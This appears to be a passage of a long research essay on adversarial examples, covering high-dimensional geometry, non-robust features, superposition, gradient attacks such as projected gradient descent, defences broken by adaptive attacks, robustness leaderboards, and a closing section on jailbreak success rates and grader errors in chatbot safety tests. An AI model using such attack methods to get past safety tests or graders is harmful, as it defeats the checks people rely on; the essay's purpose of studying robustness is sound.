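Suppose that a model's inputs are points on a sphere, and that all of its errors lie in a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. In three dimensions, this cap is far from most points, because its edge is almost 79 degrees from the equator. In 500 dimensions, there is so little surface near the pole that the cap has to extend to within 6 degrees of the equator to cover 1%. Almost every point is also near the equator, and therefore near the cap.

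Other arrangements of the errors would only bring them closer. Gilmer and colleagues rely on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes of a given size have the most extreme boundaries. It implies that, of all error sets with the same failure rate, a cap has the greatest average distance from a random point. For any model whatsoever, then, the average distance is at most about

$$d(E)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt n}.$$

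Here $n$ is the number of dimensions, no longer the number of tests. A normally distributed quantity has probability $p$ of being more than $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ standard deviations above its mean.

For a failure rate of 1%, that number is 2.33, and dividing by $\sqrt{500}\approx 22.4$ gives a distance of about 0.10. For a failure rate of one in ten million, the number is 5.20 and the distance is about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore increases the greatest possible average distance by a factor of only about 2.2.

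Random changes to an input will almost never reveal an error this close. A typical point has to move about 0.23 north to reach a cap that covers one ten-millionth of the sphere. A random step of that length is spread across 500 directions, so it typically moves the point only about 0.01 north or south. A search that can determine which direction is north can go straight to the cap.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 trained networks, ranging from a very simple design to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. Whenever the failure rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the greatest possible at that rate. Rearranging the same number of errors would therefore hardly have increased the distance, and the only way to increase it substantially on this task is to make fewer errors.

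### Wrong coefficients that cancel out

The bound doesn't apply to a model with no errors at all, and on the spheres such a model exists. Gilmer and colleagues found one with a simpler network whose errors they could work out exactly. After a rotation of the coordinates, this network calculates

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2$$

and answers "outer sphere" if the result is above 1. The $z_i$ are the rotated coordinates and the $\alpha_i$ are coefficients that depend on training. The squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one. So the network is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between $1/1.69\approx 0.59$ and 1.

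With 50 million training points, all the coefficients ended up in that range. With one million, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. Its failure rate, calculated from the coefficients, was far below one in a billion.

The network was nearly always right because a typical point has some of its length in all 500 directions. The sum is close to the average coefficient, since coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. This averaging doesn't happen for a point that lies along a single direction. If the coefficient for that direction is 1.2, the point on the inner sphere with $z_i=1$ gets a result of 1.2, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere. A test on random points measures little more than the average of the coefficients. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that a model of this kind could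 ignore 62% of the coordinates of a 2,000-dimensional input and still err only about once in $10^{14}$ points.

Further training doesn't necessarily correct the coefficients. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network with every coefficient in the right range, then trained it. The average loss on test points fell, but the loss on the worst points rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The loss depends on how confident the network is as well as on whether it is right. Training can therefore reduce the average loss by making the network more confident about typical points, even if this increases the loss on points that will almost never be drawn.

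### From spheres to photographs

A bound like the one for spheres is hard to calculate for natural photographs because nobody knows their exact distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided this problem by adding to a photograph random noise whose exact distribution they knew.

Take a correctly classified photograph $x_0$ and add a normally distributed random amount, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every brightness value. Let $\mu$ be the proportion of these noisy copies that the model gets wrong. If the model's boundary is flat, the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary. The distance from the original photograph to the nearest error is then

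$$d(x_0,E)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

For noise of size $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance from the photograph to the nearest error is $0.1\times 2.33$, or about 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions $n$, but the distance to a typical noisy copy, $\sigma\sqrt n$, grows with it. For an image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the photograph than the noisy images that the model was tested on. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, which is closer than the error. In 3,072 dimensions the noise is large in total, but its component in the direction of the boundary is typically only about 0.1.

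Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For most images, the nearest error a search found was about as far away as the formula predicts. For example, one network mislabelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. These copies were typically 31.4 away from the original. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the search accepted any wrong label, it found an error 0.024 away.

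A theorem for boundaries of any shape implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error, but it does not apply to the original photograph. Five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were close to this limit.

An error can therefore be absent from a test on clean photographs but show up in an ordinary random test on noisy ones. For this reason, Ford and colleagues recommend testing on noisy and otherwise degraded images. Removing the errors is harder than finding them. A CIFAR-10 network that they trained on images with noise of size 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The link between noise and nearby errors also has exceptions. One network for recognising handwritten digits, trained to resist small changes, became better at resisting them but did no better on noisy images.

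### Real images are not spheres

Gilmer and colleagues found that the sphere result doesn't carry over directly to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of 1.3. The hypothetical set can be this far away because digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and a set at the far end of a direction with a lot of variation is far from most digits. A digit classifier could therefore have a similar error rate with errors five times as far away.

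Later work used samples to estimate how concentrated common image collections are, and therefore how robust a classifier for them could be. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) made more accurate estimates and concluded that concentration is not the main reason, at least for the collections studied.

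In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues examined a theorem that predicts adversarial examples even for perfect classifiers. The theorem assumes that the images in each class are spread widely enough over the space of possible images. They tested this assumption on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and computer-generated pictures. The volume each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as resolution increased. With the volumes they measured, the theorem's minimum proportion of vulnerable images was below zero, so the theorem does not show that any of these images are vulnerable.

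Even so, higher resolution made the classifiers easier to fool. For one that used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to text, the average squared change per brightness value needed to fool it on 90% of the seed photographs was a tenth as large at 400 by 400 pixels as at 64 by 64. The total length of the change roughly doubled, but it was spread over 39 times as many values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

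In high dimensions, rare errors can be close to almost every input, and on the spheres they have to be. On real images the errors are closer than the geometry requires, so something else must be bringing them closer. Geometry also doesn't explain why the errors look absurd to people. If a network calls a panda an "indri", a kind of lemur, after a change that nobody can see, the distance to the boundary doesn't explain why the boundary is there.

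### Features that people do not use

A network may be responding to something real that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number that one can calculate from an image. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and write $g(x)$ for the value of a feature, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change $\delta$ to every image:

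$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A tail is a useful and robust feature of dog photographs. A faint texture might be just as useful but not robust, because an invisible change to the image can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

To show that networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image very slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship".

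They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for random guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. The visible contents of the training images were almost unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the tiny alterations. Those alterations must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of ships.

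The alterations in this experiment might make some robust features slightly predictive of the new labels. A second version deals with this problem by giving every image in a class the same wrong label, such as "ship" for every dog. A network that learned from the visible contents would then label real dogs as ships and do worse than chance. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly.

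Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, making a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both on normal images and under attack.

A network can agree with people on typical images partly because it uses features that people don't. On such images, those features nearly always occur together with the visible ones, so an agreement score can't distinguish between them. A search can, however, find images where they occur separately. The reward model that relied on the typeset box around correct answers had learned a similar feature, although people could see that one.

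Not every adversarial example relies on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't. A network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and argues that the theory of non-robust features doesn't account for them.

### Inputs unlike the natural data

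Another explanation is that an altered image no longer resembles the natural data, even if a person can't see the difference. This is hard to test with real photographs because nobody can say exactly which images are natural. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) instead trained a network to decide whether a computer-drawn curve crosses itself. Because a program drew each curve from a list of parameters, they could generate 66 million training images and recompute the right answer after any change to the parameters.

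The network was right on 98.75% of new curves. A search that altered individual pixels, by amounts that are very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. A second search could alter only the curves' parameters, so every result was another genuine curve. At its most effective, this search reduced accuracy only to 94.8%.

Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to the training images, so the training data also included images slightly off the natural ones. Accuracy under the pixel search rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were mostly on difficult curves, where a small change to the curve's parameters would have changed the right answer. A person might hesitate over those too, which is why Kindermans and Staats call them excusable in their title.

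Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples while searching only on the spheres, so not all adversarial examples lie off the natural data. Noise training also becomes less effective as images get larger. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width of the images, accuracy after noise training was 88.52% for changes as faint per pixel as before. The region around the data grows exponentially with the size of the changes, so they expect that covering it would take more and more data. Their 66 million perfectly labelled images are about 55 times as many as in the ImageNet training set. They note that noise training had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

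A network can be confident about images that are unlike natural ones. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it was, say, a cat. The results still looked like noise to a person. By one measure, these "cats" varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10. The region that the network confidently labels "cat" therefore extends in almost every direction, so a picture of a dog or an aeroplane is likely to be close to it. CLIP had an equally large region for a meaningless string of letters used in place of a description.

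Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, tended to have lower-dimensional regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions averaged about 250 dimensions. A person could recognise some of the images the search produced as horses, dogs or deer, but only for the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks.

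The high dimension of the error regions comes closest to explaining why the errors look absurd. But the measurements of a region's dimension and its distance from other images are not fully independent. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident enough. If an error is close, the search changes the noise only slightly, so the resulting images vary in nearly as many dimensions as the noise did. The measured dimension may therefore be high partly because errors are nearby, rather than being the reason they are nearby.

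### Features that share neurons

More recent accounts place the cause inside the network. A layer of a neural network often represents more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across many neurons, and these patterns overlap, so each active feature slightly activates the others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once.

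An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1, and the attacker changes an image so that each of them becomes active by 0.1. Each one contributes only 0.01 to "cat", but together they contribute 1. Natural images would almost never activate that combination, so a test on typical images would be very unlikely to include it. The change would also look meaningless to a person, because most of the features have nothing to do with cats.

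Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small artificial networks in which they could measure superposition exactly. More superposition generally made a network more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced both vulnerability and superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only one direction of cause and effect, and found that more robust versions had less superposition by an indirect measure. They suggest that superposition could also explain the result with the mislabelled images, because the tiny alterations would contain overlapping combinations of features that are useful for real photographs.

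Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. When their network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their changes to the input closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features.

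Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others too, and the same experiments suggest that this happens because the networks arrange their features similarly. An attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time when the training data allowed different arrangements, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement in every network. An attacker might therefore find errors in a model they cannot access by attacking a similar one.

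The evidence from realistic image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a restricted layer near the output and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% but the correlation fell to 0.16. Strengthening a common training penalty on large weights raised the correlation to 0.79 even without a restricted layer, so superposition may still matter in ordinary networks.

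Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but that they can also occur without it. Attackers exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, so if a developer removes one cause, another may still produce errors only slightly further from the original input.

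## How are the failures of image classifiers found, and have they been removed?

A small change to a photograph may be enough to make a classifier mislabel it, but images have thousands of dimensions, so a random change of the same size almost never causes the error. An attacker has to calculate which change to make, with the same mathematics used to train the network.

During training, a computer runs the network on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and calculates the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is high if the network gives the correct label a low probability. Here $\theta$ is the set of weights, the network's adjustable numbers. The computer then calculates the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

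An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$. The gradient is a list with one entry for each brightness value in the image. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would increase the loss. One backward pass through the network produces the entire list, whereas trial and error would take a separate run for every value.

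Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every brightness value goes up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. If the loss changes linearly with brightness, no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per value raises it more. On MNIST, the attack made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible, but people can still read the digits.

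### Why random changes miss what the gradient finds

A very simple classifier can show the difference between a calculated change and a random one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each value by 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

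To lower the score, the attacker darkens every value with a positive weight and brightens every value with a negative one. Each change moves the score by only about 0.00004, but all of them push in the same direction:

$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 5.9.$$

If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel out. The typical movement of the score is then

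$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 0.015,$$

which is 388 times smaller.

If a picture of a cat has a score of 1, an attacker can make the classifier label it "not a cat" by changing about a sixth of the values by one brightness level each. A random change to all the values would do the same only if its effect on the score were about 66 standard deviations from the average, which has a probability of less than 1 in $10^{900}$. A test with a billion random changes would therefore find no failures, and the rule of three would give a bound of 3 in a billion on the failure rate. That bound would be correct for random changes but wouldn't help predict what an attacker could do.

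In general, if the weights have an average size of $m$ and the image has $n$ values, the calculated change moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, while the effect of a random change grows only with $\sqrt n$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes neural networks vulnerable, because designers deliberately keep them close to linear so that they are easy to train. The argument is only approximately right for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its one-step adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more often along the attack's direction than along a random one.

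Since the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to recalculate it after each small step. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The search starts from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and takes steps of size $\alpha$. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ was 8/255, $\alpha$ was 2/255, and the strongest attack took 20 steps.

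A search that follows the gradient to increase the loss could get stuck at a poor local peak. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. They concluded that other gradient methods were unlikely to do much better, although they couldn't rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. This search would miss such an error, just as random testing misses ordinary adversarial examples.

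### The first results

The first such attack on deep networks was slower. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a label of their choice. For every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example very close to the original image. On AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.0065 per brightness value, less than two levels out of 255. The network labelled all the altered photographs printed in the paper "ostrich".

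On handwritten digits, an adversarial change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier's accuracy was still 51%.

To test whether the errors were accidents of one network's training, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial digits made for the first network caused an error rate of 5.9% in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A network of a different design, trained on the first half, misclassified 98% of the digits with the enlarged changes. Many of the errors therefore came from the task and the data.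 Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet close to almost every test image.

Failures can also be found without starting from a real photograph or using gradients. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the ones the network scores most highly. For a network with a 0.94% error rate on MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds were enough to produce images that looked like noise to people but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with noise. Its median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds, but for 45 of the 1,000 categories the algorithm found noise that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. With images built from regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000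 rounds, similar to AlexNet's confidence in natural photographs.

These networks had no "none of these" category, so they had to give the noise some label, but their confidence in that label is surprising. Nguyen and colleagues added a category for fooling images and retrained the networks. The retrained MNIST networks recognised the old fooling images, but new searches still found others, even after many rounds of retraining.

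### Training on the attacks

That attempt at a repair added yesterday's adversarial images to the training data. Adversarial training makes new ones continually, against the network as it currently stands. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most while moving no brightness value by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images the attack produces. The formula averages the worst-case loss near each typical image. It covers only a small region around each of these images, which excludes images such as the noise that Nguyen and colleagues evolved.

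Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on ordinary digits and one-step adversarial digits together. The error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the network learns little from them. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

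Mądry and colleagues found that training against one-step attacks was too weak a defence. When the changes to the images were larger, a network could fit the narrow range of images that the one-step attack produces and remain vulnerable to projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack. Training with the multi-step attack greatly improved accuracy under attack. One CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on ordinary images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Adversarial training also took more computation and required larger networks. Very small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same category.

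The 45.8% is the lowest of several accuracy figures for the same network, which classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 50.0% under a 7-step attack. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, since a better search may find errors that the first search missed. When Mądry and colleagues tested the network on adversarial images made for an ordinarily trained copy of it, it classified 86.0% correctly, almost as many as without any attack. A fixed collection of adversarial images therefore has the same weakness as any other static evaluation, even if the images are effective against another network. Here it would have missed nearly all of the remaining errors.

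### Defences that blocked the search and left the errors

Many other defences needed less computation than adversarial training and appeared to work better. A typical one added a step before the network, such as rounding each brightness value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, so the attack fails and the defence gets a high score.

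Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless, which they call obfuscating it. The errors were still there, and the right search could find them. For a step like rounding, they ran the defence normally in the forward direction but calculated the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. That gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the search. When a defence altered each image at random before classifying it, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

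These methods reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, kept 47% accuracy, close to the figure they had reported.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack has failed because its search is flawed rather than because the classifier is robust. One is that random guessing near an image finds errors that the gradient search misses. Another is that the attack succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit on the size of the change. It should always succeed in that case, because it can replace the whole image.

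Combining weak defences didn't help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations, including groups of detectors meant to flag suspicious images, and defeated all of them with small changes designed for each combination. An attack designed for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

After these results, people proposing a defence were expected to attack it adaptively themselves. Most tried, but many still overestimated how well their defence worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from major conferences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own careful treatment. Athalye and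 colleagues also point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

### A standard set of attacks

By 2020 it was hard to tell which published defences worked at all. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, counts more than 3,000 papers on the subject. Checking each defence by hand takes an expert a long time, and two experts may try different attacks, which makes their figures impossible to compare.

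*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that a researcher can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it is useful against defences that obfuscate them. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because some of the attacks fail badly on some networks, but in the tests at least one always worked well.

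AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every network, but the images it produces depend on the network under test, unlike those in an ordinary test set. A researcher can still design a defence, knowingly or not, that works specifically against its four attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes its leaderboard as an estimate of robustness within a reasonable computing budget. The maintainers restrict the kinds of model they accept and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's own output suggests that it has overestimated a network's robustness.

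This division of labour seems sensible. The standard attacks filter out defences that don't work and allow the rest to be compared, but they can't establish that the rest have no errors left for a specialist to find.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The newest of these robust networks dates from 2024, and two later or larger efforts report higher accuracy under attack on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about a billion parameters on about a billion images, and it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54%.

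| Images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Most robust on the leaderboard | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | Most robust on the leaderboard | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The leaderboard figures are for attacks that can change each brightness value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The 2017 figure was measured with projected gradient descent and would probably be a little lower with AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifiers that Bunzel lists score 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images.

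Image classifiers have become more robust since 2017, but the failures have not been removed. Under attack, the most robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on the leaderboard each misclassify about one in five of the images they normally classify correctly.

Protection against one kind of change also carries over only partly to others. All the figures in the table are for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value separately. The network of Wang and colleagues scored 46.7% when the limit applied instead to the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. This score and the one in the table depend on where each limit is set, so the drop isn't an exact measure of lost protection, but an attacker can choose whichever kind of change works best.

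There are reasons to think the CIFAR-10 figures are too low, and others to think they are too high. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network to 74% robust accuracy and then showed people the altered images that had fooled it (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). From this small study, they estimated that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked images. The other 10% had changed so much that the label no longer fitted, such as a picture of a horse that no longer looked clearly like a horse. The benchmark counts a network as wrong on such an image even if it gives the answer a person would give, so a fair target is nearer 90% than 100%.

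Part of the measured progress in robustness may come from training on images similar to the test images, and that part would not carry over to new photographs. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) examined the artificial images that many leading networks train on in huge numbers. Some of these closely resemble test images, and robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on only the most similar 1% of the artificial images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

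Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much computation it would take to close the gap by scale alone. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results, which levels off near 90%, about the same as human accuracy. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the chips then in use. Their best network had used a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and better training methods would change it. But it suggests that existing methods would have to improve a lot before anyone could solve even this small problem by scaling up.

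Chatbots that accept pictures are also vulnerable to gradient search, because the gradient can be traced from the words of the answer back to the pixels. Many open models process the picture with an encoder like CLIP. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 vision models, including some trained by contrastive learning, the method behind CLIP, on sets of up to 22 billion images. They remained vulnerable to altered images, though attacks succeeded less often on models with more training data. The alterations included random noise, masks and changes of style, but none were chosen using the model's gradient, so the results don't show how the models would perform in the worst case. Bartoldson and colleagues mention that researchers have questioned whether adversarial training is practical for large language and vision-language models, which are already very expensive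 to train without it.

### Changes that people see too

Robust accuracy counts the errors that remain within a given distance. Another way to judge a robust network is to look at the errors themselves. If the network has learned something close to the human category, a change that alters its answer should also alter a person's.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an attack that made larger and larger changes to the images given to the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. By the time the network's accuracy dropped sharply, the changes no longer looked like meaningless speckle. The attack had removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or had rubbed out the left side of an 8 to make a 3.

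Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) trained ImageNet classifiers to resist small changes to photographs, then searched for larger changes that would alter the classifiers' answers. When they showed the altered photographs to people for up to 0.8 seconds, the people's answers changed too. The total length of the changes was at most 30, whereas two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of length 30 had no effect on people's judgements, so nobody would have found by chance the changes that the search against the robust classifiers found.

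Images that fool ordinary networks can mislead people who see them only briefly, as Bartoldson and colleagues note in their review of this work, but with robust networks people may get the category wrong even with extra time. So adversarial training brings the network's boundaries closer to human ones, at least in the directions that the search explores, as well as pushing the errors slightly further away. The changes in the experiment were fairly large, however. The ImageNet benchmark allows each value in the image to change by up to 4/255, which for an image that size gives a total length of about 6, and the largest changes in the experiment were about five times as long. At the benchmark's distance, robust networks still make many mistakes that people don't.

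In 2018, two AI-safety researchers disagreed about how far these failures can be removed, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces. Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every small variation of an image correctly simply takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent would keep odd errors that a powerful search could find, and that no feasible amount of computing power would remove them all. The essay treats the experiment with human viewers as some evidence for Christiano's view. The estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues also fits his view, since their curve eventually reaches the human level, but getting there would take $10^{30}$ operations for just ten categories of tiny pictures, which is little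 help to anyone who needs a robust classifier soon.

A reader's comment on the essay raises a different objection, which more computing power would not answer. Adversarial training requires someone to specify in advance which changes an attacker may make, and it assumes that none of those changes alters the correct label. Both are workable approximations for photographs, although the horse that stopped looking like a horse shows that a permitted change can alter the correct label. For a model that judges whether a plan or a situation is good, nobody has a comparable measure of distance, so a person would have to label the altered cases one at a time. Those labels would be slow and expensive to collect, and the experiment with human viewers suggests that a search could find cases that the person misjudges.

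## What do searches find in language models that pass fixed safety tests?

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer. To test this, they usually send the model a fixed list of requests it should refuse. Some tests add known attack strings, pieces of text that got earlier models to comply. A grader, usually another language model, then decides whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer, and developers treat a rate near zero as a good result.

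Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety test scores for 78 models. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. People originally found the attacks by searching for them in public competitions, but the test is a fixed set of tasks.

The grader is also a learned model and makes errors of its own. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared automated grading with human labels on 600 answers and found 89.0% agreement. The automated graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that people did not count as successful attacks, but missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

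### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

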